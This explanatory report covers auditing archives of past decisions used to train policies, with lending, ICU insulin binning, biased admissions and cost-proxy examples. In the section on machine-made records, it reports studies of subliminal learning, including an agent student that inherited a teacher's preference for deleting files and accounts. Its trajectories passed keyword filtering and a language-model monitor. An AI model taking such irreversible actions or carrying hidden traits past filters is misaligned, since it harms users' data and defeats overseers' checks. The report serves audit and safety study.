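# Learning policies from past decisions: when they can be trusted and how to audit the data

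## Learning to decide from records of past decisions

Banks, hospitals, courts and factories keep records of decisions made by people and machines, such as who got a loan, what dose a doctor gave, which defendants a judge released before trial, and how an operator steered a robot arm. Learning from past decisions means using these records to build a rule that makes the same kind of decision automatically or advises the person who makes it. Such rules are widely used. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It also describes similar tools in hospitals, schools, job centres and housing offices.

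In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program usually learns by trial and error, taking actions and adjusting to the results. This works for a board game, but in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider it out of the question to use a partly trained program on intensive care patients. The program can instead learn from existing records, which are often plentiful and can be studied without putting any new patient at risk. However, these records cover only the choices people made and what followed, and much of the work of an audit comes from this limitation.

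### What a decision record holds

A *policy* is a rule that takes the facts of a case and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. "Refuse every applicant with a credit score below 620" is a policy, and so is "show each of 80 garments equally often". Researchers write π(a | x) for the probability that policy π takes action a when the facts are x. A loan officer who decides by habit also has a policy, even if she could not write it down.

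A *decision record* logs what the decider knew in one case, what the decider did and, if anyone observed it, what happened next. Mortgage lending is a good example because many US lenders must file a line of data for each application with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* lists 110 fields for each line. The record below uses a few of them, with the guide's sample values where it provides them, and adds two rows that an auditor would want.

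| Field | Entry | Part of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $110,500 | Facts of the case |
| Credit score | 650 | Facts of the case |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 42.95% | Facts of the case |
| Automated underwriting result | Refer/Eligible | Facts of the case (advice from software) |
| Action taken | Loan originated | Action |
| Probability of this action | No entry | Propensity |
| Repayment | Defaulted in month 14 | Outcome, from the lender's own books |

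The underwriting row shows that several decision-makers may have contributed to the decision in this file. The form can list up to five automated systems and their results for a single application, and a loan officer may have followed or overruled them. The *behaviour policy* is everyone and everything whose decisions fill the archive, treated as one policy. For convenience, it describes forty officers with different temperaments as if they followed a single rule that grants, say, 70% of the applications that look like this one.

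That 70% is a *propensity*, the probability that the behaviour policy took a given action in a given case. If officers granted 70 of 100 applications that look alike on paper, the propensity is about 0.7 for a grant and 0.3 for a refusal. If they granted all 100, the archive has no example of a refusal in such a case, and computation cannot supply one.

Software that chooses at random can log the propensity exactly. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, published such a log from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion retailer, which ran two recommendation policies side by side for seven days in November 2019. One picked garments uniformly at random. The other, Thompson sampling, showed a garment more often as evidence grew that visitors clicked on it. Each row records the garment shown, facts about the garment and the visitor, the probability that the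 policy would show that garment in that position, and whether the visitor clicked. The largest campaign had 80 garments, so the random policy's propensity was 1 in 80 for each.

Few archives are this complete. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016) describes software for such experiments in which the propensity is an optional field. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), where the action is the choice of a prompt for a language model, also makes it optional. If the propensity wasn't logged, an analyst has to estimate it from the records. Human decisions have no such number to log, because a judge, for example, doesn't choose at random with set probabilities.

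A *trajectory* is a sequence of linked decisions about one case, such as one patient's stay or one attempt by a robot to pick up a cup. What a nurse does at noon affects the condition of the patient the doctor sees at one o'clock, so the decisions cannot be judged separately. Reconstructing a trajectory from records can also take guesswork. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) concerns children on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The raw data had no explicit times for the clinicians' interventions, so the researchers had to infer them from the readings.

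A *reward* is a number somebody assigns to the outcome of a decision, such as a borrower defaulting, to express a judgement about how much that outcome matters. The learner tries to make the total reward along a trajectory as large as possible. Later rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

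### Three uses of an archive

The simplest way to learn from these records is *behaviour cloning*, or copying past decisions. A developer trains a model to predict the recorded action from the facts of each case, then lets the model act on its predictions. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van from examples of human driving. Behaviour cloning is appealing largely because it needs only the facts and the actions, not outcomes, rewards or propensities.

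A method that copies past decisions needs good decisions to copy. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that the method assumes an expert produced the data. A larger archive does not remove the need for expert data, because more records of mediocre decisions only help the method copy those decisions more exactly.

Developers can sometimes correct past decisions before training a model to copy them. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) studies when salespeople should give up on a call. The salespeople's own choices were not reliably good, so the researchers used each finished conversation to work out the best moment to quit, and trained the model on that. This was possible because a finished call reveals the result of persisting, and the result of quitting earlier is easy to work out, since it would have meant less time spent and no sale. The record of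 a finished course of chemotherapy doesn't reveal how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

A second use is to predict an outcome and base the decision on the prediction. The model estimates a risk R(x), the probability of some event given the facts x, and the decision depends on whether R(x) is above a threshold t. The threshold should depend on the possible gains and losses. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default. A loan with default probability p breaks even when 1,000 × (1 − p) = 5,000 × p, which gives p = 1/6, so the lender should refuse anyone whose risk is above about 17%.

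This use requires recorded outcomes under the decision now being considered. Liu and colleagues point out that most deployed models pool all past outcomes, including those that earlier decision-makers acted to change. If a county has begun to offer services that reduce rearrests, a model fitted to earlier years will overstate the risk that defendants pose today. They also distinguish the risk a person faces without help from the difference that help would make. A housing office that ranks applicants by risk may pass over the people who would benefit most from a flat, because high risk does not always mean high benefit.

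Estimating that difference from records requires two conditions, overlap and unconfoundedness. Overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of each decision. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same recorded facts, no unrecorded reason for the decision was also related to the outcome. An analyst can partly check overlap by counting how often each decision was made for each kind of case. Unconfoundedness is harder to check because the records omit some reasons for decisions, such as a defendant's manner in court.

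The most ambitious use of past decisions is to look for a policy that earns more reward than the recorded one. Doing this from a fixed archive, without trying anything new, is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Older papers often call it "batch" or "off-policy" reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids both terms for this purpose because each can also describe methods that keep collecting data as they learn. An auditor who sees either term should check whether the method collects new data.

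Offline reinforcement learning needs the most complete records, which must include the facts, the action, the reward and, for linked decisions, the situation that came next. But it can learn from poor decisions as well as good ones, because a recorded mistake shows what the bad action led to. Levine and colleagues describe the central difficulty as answering "what if" questions. A policy can do better than past decision-makers only by acting differently from them, and the more its actions differ from theirs, the less evidence the records contain about the consequences.

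Success then depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the archive contains the actions a new policy would take in the situations where it would take them. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure coverage with a coefficient, C*. For each pair of situation and action, they divide its share under the best possible policy by its share in the archive, and C* is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 when the best policy produced the data. If the best lending policy would devote 10% of its decisions to small loans for people with short credit histories, and such loans make up 0.5% of the archive, C* is at least 20. If the archive has no such loans, C* is infinite. In practice nobody knows the best policy, so C* is more useful for thinking about coverage than as a number an auditor could calculate from the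 data.

### What "trusted" can mean

People who call a policy trustworthy may mean that it reproduces the past decisions it learned from, that it makes better decisions than those, or that it is safe in the setting where it will run. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A developer can easily test how well a policy reproduces past decisions by holding back part of the archive and counting how often the policy's action matches the recorded one. But a good match does not guarantee good results, even if the original decision-makers were skilled. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier robot study, robomimic, which compared versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The version with the lowest error on held-back demonstrations could perform 50 to 100% worse on the robot than the best version. Robots are a hard case because a small error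 early in a movement puts the arm in a position the demonstrator was never in. A loan decision is a single step, so the gap between matching past decisions and getting good results is probably smaller.

Even perfect agreement with past decisions would not show that a policy improves on them, because an exact copy of a lending department earns what the department earned. If a policy agrees with the record in 98% of cases, any gain has to come from the other 2%, and the agreement rate doesn't measure whether the policy's decisions in those cases are better.

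Showing that one policy does better than another requires comparing their results. ZOZOTOWN could do this directly because both of its policies had served real visitors. In its largest campaign, 0.35% of the random policy's recommendations drew a click, against 0.50% for Thompson sampling. An auditor usually has records from only one policy and must estimate the other's results. Accurate prediction can't replace this comparison, because a forecast helps only if somebody acts on it and the action works. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout, which suggested weak or null effects on students' success. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a programme that combined data with advisers raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

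Whether a policy is safe depends on where it is used and on its worst cases as well as its average results. A dosing policy can improve the average patient's blood sugar and still send a few patients dangerously low. A tool can also fail when it is used in a new place. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital alarm, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. A policy can also be safe without being an improvement. A lender that refuses every applicant will have no defaults, but it will also have no business.

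Few medical studies of offline reinforcement learning have tested policies in actual use. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found three with a prospective trial in humans. Two more used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone. This reliance matters because estimates from historical data are not dependable. In the paper's simulated trial, some of the estimates were large gains for policies that actually did no better than the original decisions, or did worse.

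### A lender with 10,000 applications

A lender might want to automate its loan decisions using records of 10,000 past applications. Each record contains the facts the applicant supplied and the loan officer's decision. The officers granted 6,000 loans and refused 4,000. Borrowers repaid 5,400 of the granted loans and defaulted on 600, a default rate of 10%. The records contain no repayment data for the 4,000 refused applications.

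A developer could put this file to any of the three uses. A model that copies the officers would learn from all 10,000 decisions, but its score could mislead, because a model that grants every application would agree with the officers 60% of the time. A model that predicts default would learn from 6,000 outcomes, all from applicants the officers had approved. A developer looking for a better policy would want to know which refusals were mistakes.

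Any of these models might learn from the file who repays, or only who made a good impression on a loan officer. The 600 defaults may not have been bad decisions, since a sensible lender expects some loans to default, and the 5,400 repaid loans may not all have been good ones. The officers may also have had reasons that the file doesn't record.

The auditor first checks where the records came from, because an error there affects every later figure. The auditor then settles which past decisions count as good, accounts for outcomes nobody observed, and tests whether the decisions were made for reasons missing from the record. The next steps are to choose between copying past decisions and improving on them, filter the examples, and estimate how the new policy would perform. The last step is to test the policy in use.

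## Tracing where the records come from

A lender's file of 10,000 applications usually reflects more than its officers' decisions, because several people and programs shape it before a developer opens it. Underwriting software screens applicants, officers type in some facts and leave out others, a database replaces old values with new ones, and an analyst cleans the result. An auditor can follow the file through these stages in order.

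### Questions to ask about an archive

The auditor first finds out who or what made each decision. Decisions recorded under "loan officer" may include refusals that no officer saw, because software turned away everyone with a credit score below 620. Plotting the share of loans granted against credit score can reveal this. If the share jumps from 0% to 45% at exactly 620, a fixed rule is probably at work, since people seldom apply such an exact cutoff. The records then contain no granted loans below 620, so they provide no evidence about whether those applicants would have repaid.

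Decision-makers also work under rules and incentives that change over time. Suppose the bank lowered its minimum score from 640 to 620 one June and began paying officers a bonus for each loan. The archive would then mix decisions from two behaviour policies, and an officer may have granted a loan in July more because of the bonus than because of the applicant's merits. The auditor should ask for dated versions of the lending manual and the pay plan, and compare decisions before and after each change. In a hospital, the equivalents include treatment guidelines and the number of free beds.

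The auditor next establishes what the decision-maker could see at the time. Many databases keep only the latest value of a field. If the bank refreshes credit scores every month, a defaulter's score in the file may date from after the default, and a model would learn to predict defaults from their consequences. The auditor can catch this by checking when each value entered the database and setting aside any that arrived after the decision.

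The auditor then asks what people wrote down and when. A nurse who changes a drip at 10:05 may not enter the change until 10:40, so the order of entries can differ from the order of events. The auditor also needs dates for outcomes. If the bank counts a loan as defaulted after 90 days without payment, a loan granted last month cannot have defaulted yet. If 1,000 of the bank's 6,000 loans were granted last month, all 600 defaults come from the other 5,000, and the default rate among those is 12%, compared with 10% across all loans.

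Last, the auditor checks what somebody later removed or changed. Suppose 1,200 applicants withdrew after an officer quoted them a high interest rate, and an analyst deleted their applications as incomplete. The bank received 11,200 applications and granted 54% of them, but the file shows 60%. To find such gaps, the auditor runs the cleaning script on the raw export and counts the rows after each step. There should be a reason for every row removed. A recount can reveal errors even in a published dataset.

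### What good documentation looks like

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this kind of information in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and how to use it. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what each row represents, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it.

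For an archive of decisions, the answers need to be specific enough for an auditor to check. "Loan officers made the decisions" is of little use. A better entry would read: "Forty officers decided all applications with scores of 620 or more. Software refused the rest. We removed 1,200 withdrawn applications and kept them in a separate file."

A log that stores propensities allows a stricter check. ZOZOTOWN's random policy shows each garment with a propensity of 1 in 80, so each should appear about 12,500 times in a million recommendations, with a standard deviation of about 111. If one garment appeared 14,000 times, chance could not plausibly explain it, and either the policy or the logging differed from the description. Archives of human decisions rarely allow a test this strict, so their documentation matters more.

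An auditor may also doubt a vendor's statement about which archive a policy came from. *ORL-Auditor* (2023) describes a test for this, originally meant to help dataset owners catch unlicensed use. The tester trains several policies on the archive, then trains a separate model to predict the total reward following each action. If the suspect policy's actions score much like those of the tester's policies, it probably learned from the same archive. The paper reports accuracy above 95% and a false positive rate below 2.88% across three tasks. A match supports the vendor's statement but doesn't show that the archive's records are accurate.

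### How regular time intervals can reverse cause and effect

Some seemingly routine changes to an archive alter what its records mean. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most offline reinforcement learning methods are designed for decisions at regular steps. Researchers therefore often group the records into fixed intervals, which is called *binning*. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data resampled to a regular schedule, and four-hour intervals are standard in sepsis research.

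Analysts who bin records into time intervals must choose which measurements to pair with each decision. If they average glucose readings over the same interval as an insulin decision, the average may include readings taken after the nurse acted. The model would then learn from information the nurse could not have had. The recommended fix is to use readings from the previous interval, but this creates a different error.

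Suppose a patient's glucose is 7.2 mmol/L at 08:30 and 7.6 at 09:30, both normal, with insulin running at 2 units an hour. At 10:40 it has risen to 14.2, and at 10:54 the nurse doubles the insulin to 4 units an hour. A reading at 11:45 shows 12.6. An analyst then groups the record into two-hour intervals:

| Processed record | How the analyst gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose before the decision | Average of readings from 08:00 to 10:00 | 7.4 mmol/L |
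| Insulin decision | 2 units an hour for 54 minutes, then 4 for 66 minutes | 3.1 units an hour |
| Glucose after the decision | Average of readings from 10:00 to 12:00 | 13.4 mmol/L |

The nurse raised the insulin because the patient's glucose was high, but in the processed record, the glucose is normal when the insulin is raised and climbs afterward. A policy that copies this record would learn to give more insulin to patients who don't need it, and one that learns from outcomes could infer that insulin raises glucose.

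Frost and colleagues counted such cases among 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Massachusetts hospital. Staff increased insulin after a high reading 39,342 times, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and reduced or stopped it after a low reading 2,049 times, with a median delay of 8 minutes. The researchers treated a reading and its response as reversed when both fell in the same interval, as more than 70% of pairs did. This is unsurprising given the short delays. If a reading is equally likely to come at any point in an interval, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour interval about 77% of the time (1 − 14/60), and in the same four-hour interval about 94% of the time.

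Averaging also hid dangerous readings. A low of 3.2 and a high of 11.0 average to 7.1, which looks healthy. When staff adjusted the insulin several times within an interval, binning merged the adjustments into a single decision that staff had never made.

To test whether these distortions harm a policy, the researchers used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They split 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, six for validation and six for the final test. A program of moderate skill acted as the clinician and adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers then used its decisions to train behaviour cloning and two offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. They trained each method on the original record and on versions resampled at ten minutes,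 two hours and four hours.

With the original timings, both forms of offline reinforcement learning produced policies that beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour intervals, all three methods did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on the original timings. Of the combinations using resampled data, only implicit Q-learning at ten-minute intervals improved on the clinician, and its gain was modest.

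An auditor who relied on historical data would have missed the damage. Fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts a policy's results from past records, forecast returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies trained on binned data achieved in the simulator. The forecasts relied on the same binned records, so the errors that had distorted the policies also inflated their forecast returns.

The ten-minute version produced fairly accurate forecasts because nobody had averaged the readings, but it failed in another way, by splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions. A policy trained on it learns to choose doses as if the dose could be changed every ten minutes, so it may choose one that is safe for ten minutes but harmful over two hours.

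The researchers recommend keeping the actual time gaps between decisions and discounting later rewards according to how much time has passed. With γ at 0.99 per ten-minute step, the learner multiplies the value of what follows a two-hour infusion by 0.99¹², or about 0.89.

The 60% figure comes from this simulator and may not hold on a real ward. The simulated clinician acted at random times, while real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The virtual patients also had only a few recorded measurements, so averaging may have deprived the policies of more information than it would with a full hospital record. The researchers did not test methods that first build a model of how patients respond. The count of reversed pairs, however, comes from real patients, and an auditor with the raw timestamps can repeat it on any hospital's archive before anyone trains a policy.

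### When another model made the records

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a cheaper system. The archive then consists of machine decisions, and reading it and deleting the bad examples may not make it safe. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to them, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

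In the basic experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. They trained a control student on lists from a model without the trait. They also tested harmful tendencies, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

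Their explanation is that when a teacher and student start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs can move its weights towards the teacher's. The student may then pick up the teacher's other behaviours too.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to preferences for politicians and actors, and to training data made of chess moves. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally more weakly. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training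 on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect.

The same researchers used a simple statistical classifier to try to distinguish ordinary numbers from those generated by a teacher model that favored pandas. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. A more sophisticated test might do better, but a person reading the numbers would be unlikely to notice anything.

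Researchers disagree about when the effect appears. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient training method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, 50.4% of a student's answers named wolves when it had the same instructions as in training, compared with 12.9% when it had none and 8.9% for the untrained model.

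*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer after training all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. Transfer therefore doesn't always require LoRA, though LoRA may still matter in larger models.

They also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. They ran many versions of the experiment and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. For all the pairs below, the count was higher than chance would produce.

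| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

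These results count against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the two models must start from the same weights. But transfer between less closely related models was usually small, and other researchers have found none. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by learning from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions when both were based on the same model. A student based on a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

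Altering the data sometimes removes the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removed it. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original preference and OLMo students 5 to 36%, so a developer can't assume that scrambling an archive makes it safe.

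In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them, a trait that matters in decision records. The teacher then produced 400 trajectories for tasks that called for no deletion, such as listing a directory, and the researchers discarded every trajectory containing a destructive word or tool. They trained a student on the rest and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

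The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, against 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase did not come from the teacher's bias. A control student, whose teacher was trained on the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In another test, the models could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. There, 33.9% of the biased student's attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

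The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs of the same experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The student mostly followed explicit instructions not to delete, so the change was in what it did when it had no instructions about deleting.

A second language model, asked to flag any hint of destruction, removed one trajectory out of 1,200, and the average rate did not fall. The first filter may have contributed to the problem. It kept between 64 and 245 of the 400 trajectories in each run, so which tasks remained could carry information about the teacher. An auditor could approve every remaining trajectory and still miss that. Results from larger models weaken this explanation, because the trait passed to them even when the filter kept most of the data.

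For machine-made records, the auditor needs the teacher's exact name and version, its standing instructions, any further training it received, and the number of examples each filter removed. The auditor should also find out whether the student and teacher share a base model, because the risk of hidden transfer is greatest when they do. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both on ambiguous tasks, which can reveal a bias that reading the archive would not. A small lending model trained from scratch on another system's decisions shares no starting weights with that system, so hidden transfer is probably less of a concern than the model simply copying bad decisions.

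### Recordings of people at work

An archive can also mix human and machine decisions without marking which are which. For example, a company might record its employees' screens, clicks and keystrokes to train an agent to do office tasks. If an employee accepts a reply drafted by an AI assistant, the recording shows a person sending a message that a model wrote. The auditor would need a log of the assistant's suggestions to separate the employee's decisions from the model's.

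Recording may also change how people work. Employees who know that a manager can watch the recording may follow the manual more closely than usual, and the agent would then learn a procedure that nobody normally uses. The recording would also miss a phone call that explained why an employee cancelled an order. If the company lets people opt out, the auditor should check whether those who opt out do different work from those who don't. If the company first collected the recordings for security, employees may never have expected it to use them to train an agent to replace them.

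### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these questions a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used to assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers of high-risk systems that learn from data must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. These practices must cover:

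- how the developers collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected it;
- how they labelled, cleaned, updated and combined it;
- what they assume the data measures and represents;
- whether enough suitable data is available, and which gaps stand in the way of meeting the law;
- which biases could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and how to detect, prevent and reduce them.

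The article calls for particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This applies to the lender, which sees repayments only from the applicants it approves. The data must also suit the place and people the developers intend the system for, so a lender could not assume that records from one country would be suitable in another.

The Commission's summary at the top of the page describes the required data as "free of errors", but the binding text requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" for the intended purpose. A developer with an imperfect archive can therefore comply, but has to identify its shortcomings and work out how to address them.

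Article 10 mainly covers what developers must examine. Article 11 and Annex IV require developers to document it. In the version adopted in 2024, these provisions required datasheets covering the data's provenance and how developers selected, labelled and cleaned it.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the package was published on 24 July, three days before it entered into force. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit and employment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission expects the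 main stages to be complete by that date, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

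## Deciding which past decisions count as good

Even when an archive's history is well documented, an auditor still has to decide which of its decisions a new policy should learn from. The auditor can judge a decision by whether experts agree with it, whether it follows a written rule, how it turned out, or what independent reviewers think of it now.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a lender's manual caps the debt-to-income ratio at 43%. An officer lends to a woman at 44%, noting that she is about to pay off her car. Eight months later she loses her job and defaults. The loan broke the rule and ended badly, but most experienced officers might have granted it, and so might a reviewer who reads the note about the car.

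### What each standard can miss

Agreement with experts is useful when nobody can observe the right answer soon enough, or at all. It also draws on knowledge experts have never written down. But experts can all make the same mistake, and a policy that repeats it will still score well.

A written rule is easier to check. Two auditors who apply it to the same file should reach the same result, and a refused applicant can find out why. But a rule may be out of date or too crude for some cases. The loan at 44% is an error according to the manual, although officers may add the most value by making exceptions like this. If the manual fully described good lending, the lender could program it directly instead of learning from past decisions.

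Outcomes depend less on anyone's opinion, but they depend partly on luck. Suppose the lender with the 17% risk threshold, which earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, made 1,000 loans at a risk of 5% and 100 at a risk of 40%. On average, the results would be:

| | Loans at 5% risk | Loans at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected result per loan | $700 gain | $1,400 loss |
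| Repaid | 950 | 60 |
| Defaulted | 50 | 40 |

Suppose a lender made 1,000 good decisions, with a 5% default rate, and 100 bad ones, with a 40% default rate. A developer who keeps only the repaid loans as good examples will keep 60 of the bad decisions and discard 50 of the good ones. More than half of the defaults came from good decisions. The outcome of a single loan is therefore weak evidence about the decision, but the default rate of a group is much stronger evidence, since 40% is hard to mistake for 5%. An auditor who wants to use outcomes should group similar cases and judge the decisions by the group's results.

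Independent reviewers can consider the reasons for a decision and apply current standards to it. They should see only what the original decision-maker knew. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse when they learned it had ended badly. Because reviewers are expensive, they usually see only a sample of cases. They also work from the file without having met the applicant. Reviewers from the same department as the original officers may miss the same things.

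### A faithful copy of biased selectors

In an early example, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program that closely copied expert decisions and was unlawful. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, describe how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 it was making all the initial selections.

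The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

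Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. Testing how often the program matched the selectors' decisions could not have revealed this bias, and would have given a fairer program a lower score. If the selectors wrongly refused 60 of 2,000 applicants and interviewed 60 others instead, a fair program would differ from their decisions on 120 applicants. It would score 94%, while a program that copied the discrimination perfectly would score 100%.

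Comparing St George's with other schools would not have helped either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Interpreting these percentages requires the share of applicants with such names, which was unavailable because the application form did not record race. The commission recommended adding a question about race. Auditors face the same difficulty with any archive that omits group membership, since the omission can hide unequal treatment without ending it.

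The school accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures, according to UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*, a written answer from a minister. It also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

### Health cost in place of health need

A developer who distrusts past decisions may prefer to predict an outcome, but the recorded outcome is often a *proxy*, a stand-in for the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to find patients for special care programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

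The researchers examined 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict total costs in the next, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

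The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the algorithm only against its stated target, cost, would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. They scored no higher because hospitals and insurers spent less on them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so the gap must have other causes. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest difficulties with transport and time off work, lower trust in doctors,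 and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme with no such gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used the patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict in practice. The researchers therefore also trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

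| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but reduced the number of the most expensive cases found. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

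The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, so the count probably misses some illness among people who seldom see a doctor. Changing the target also didn't test the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients would gain the most from the programme.

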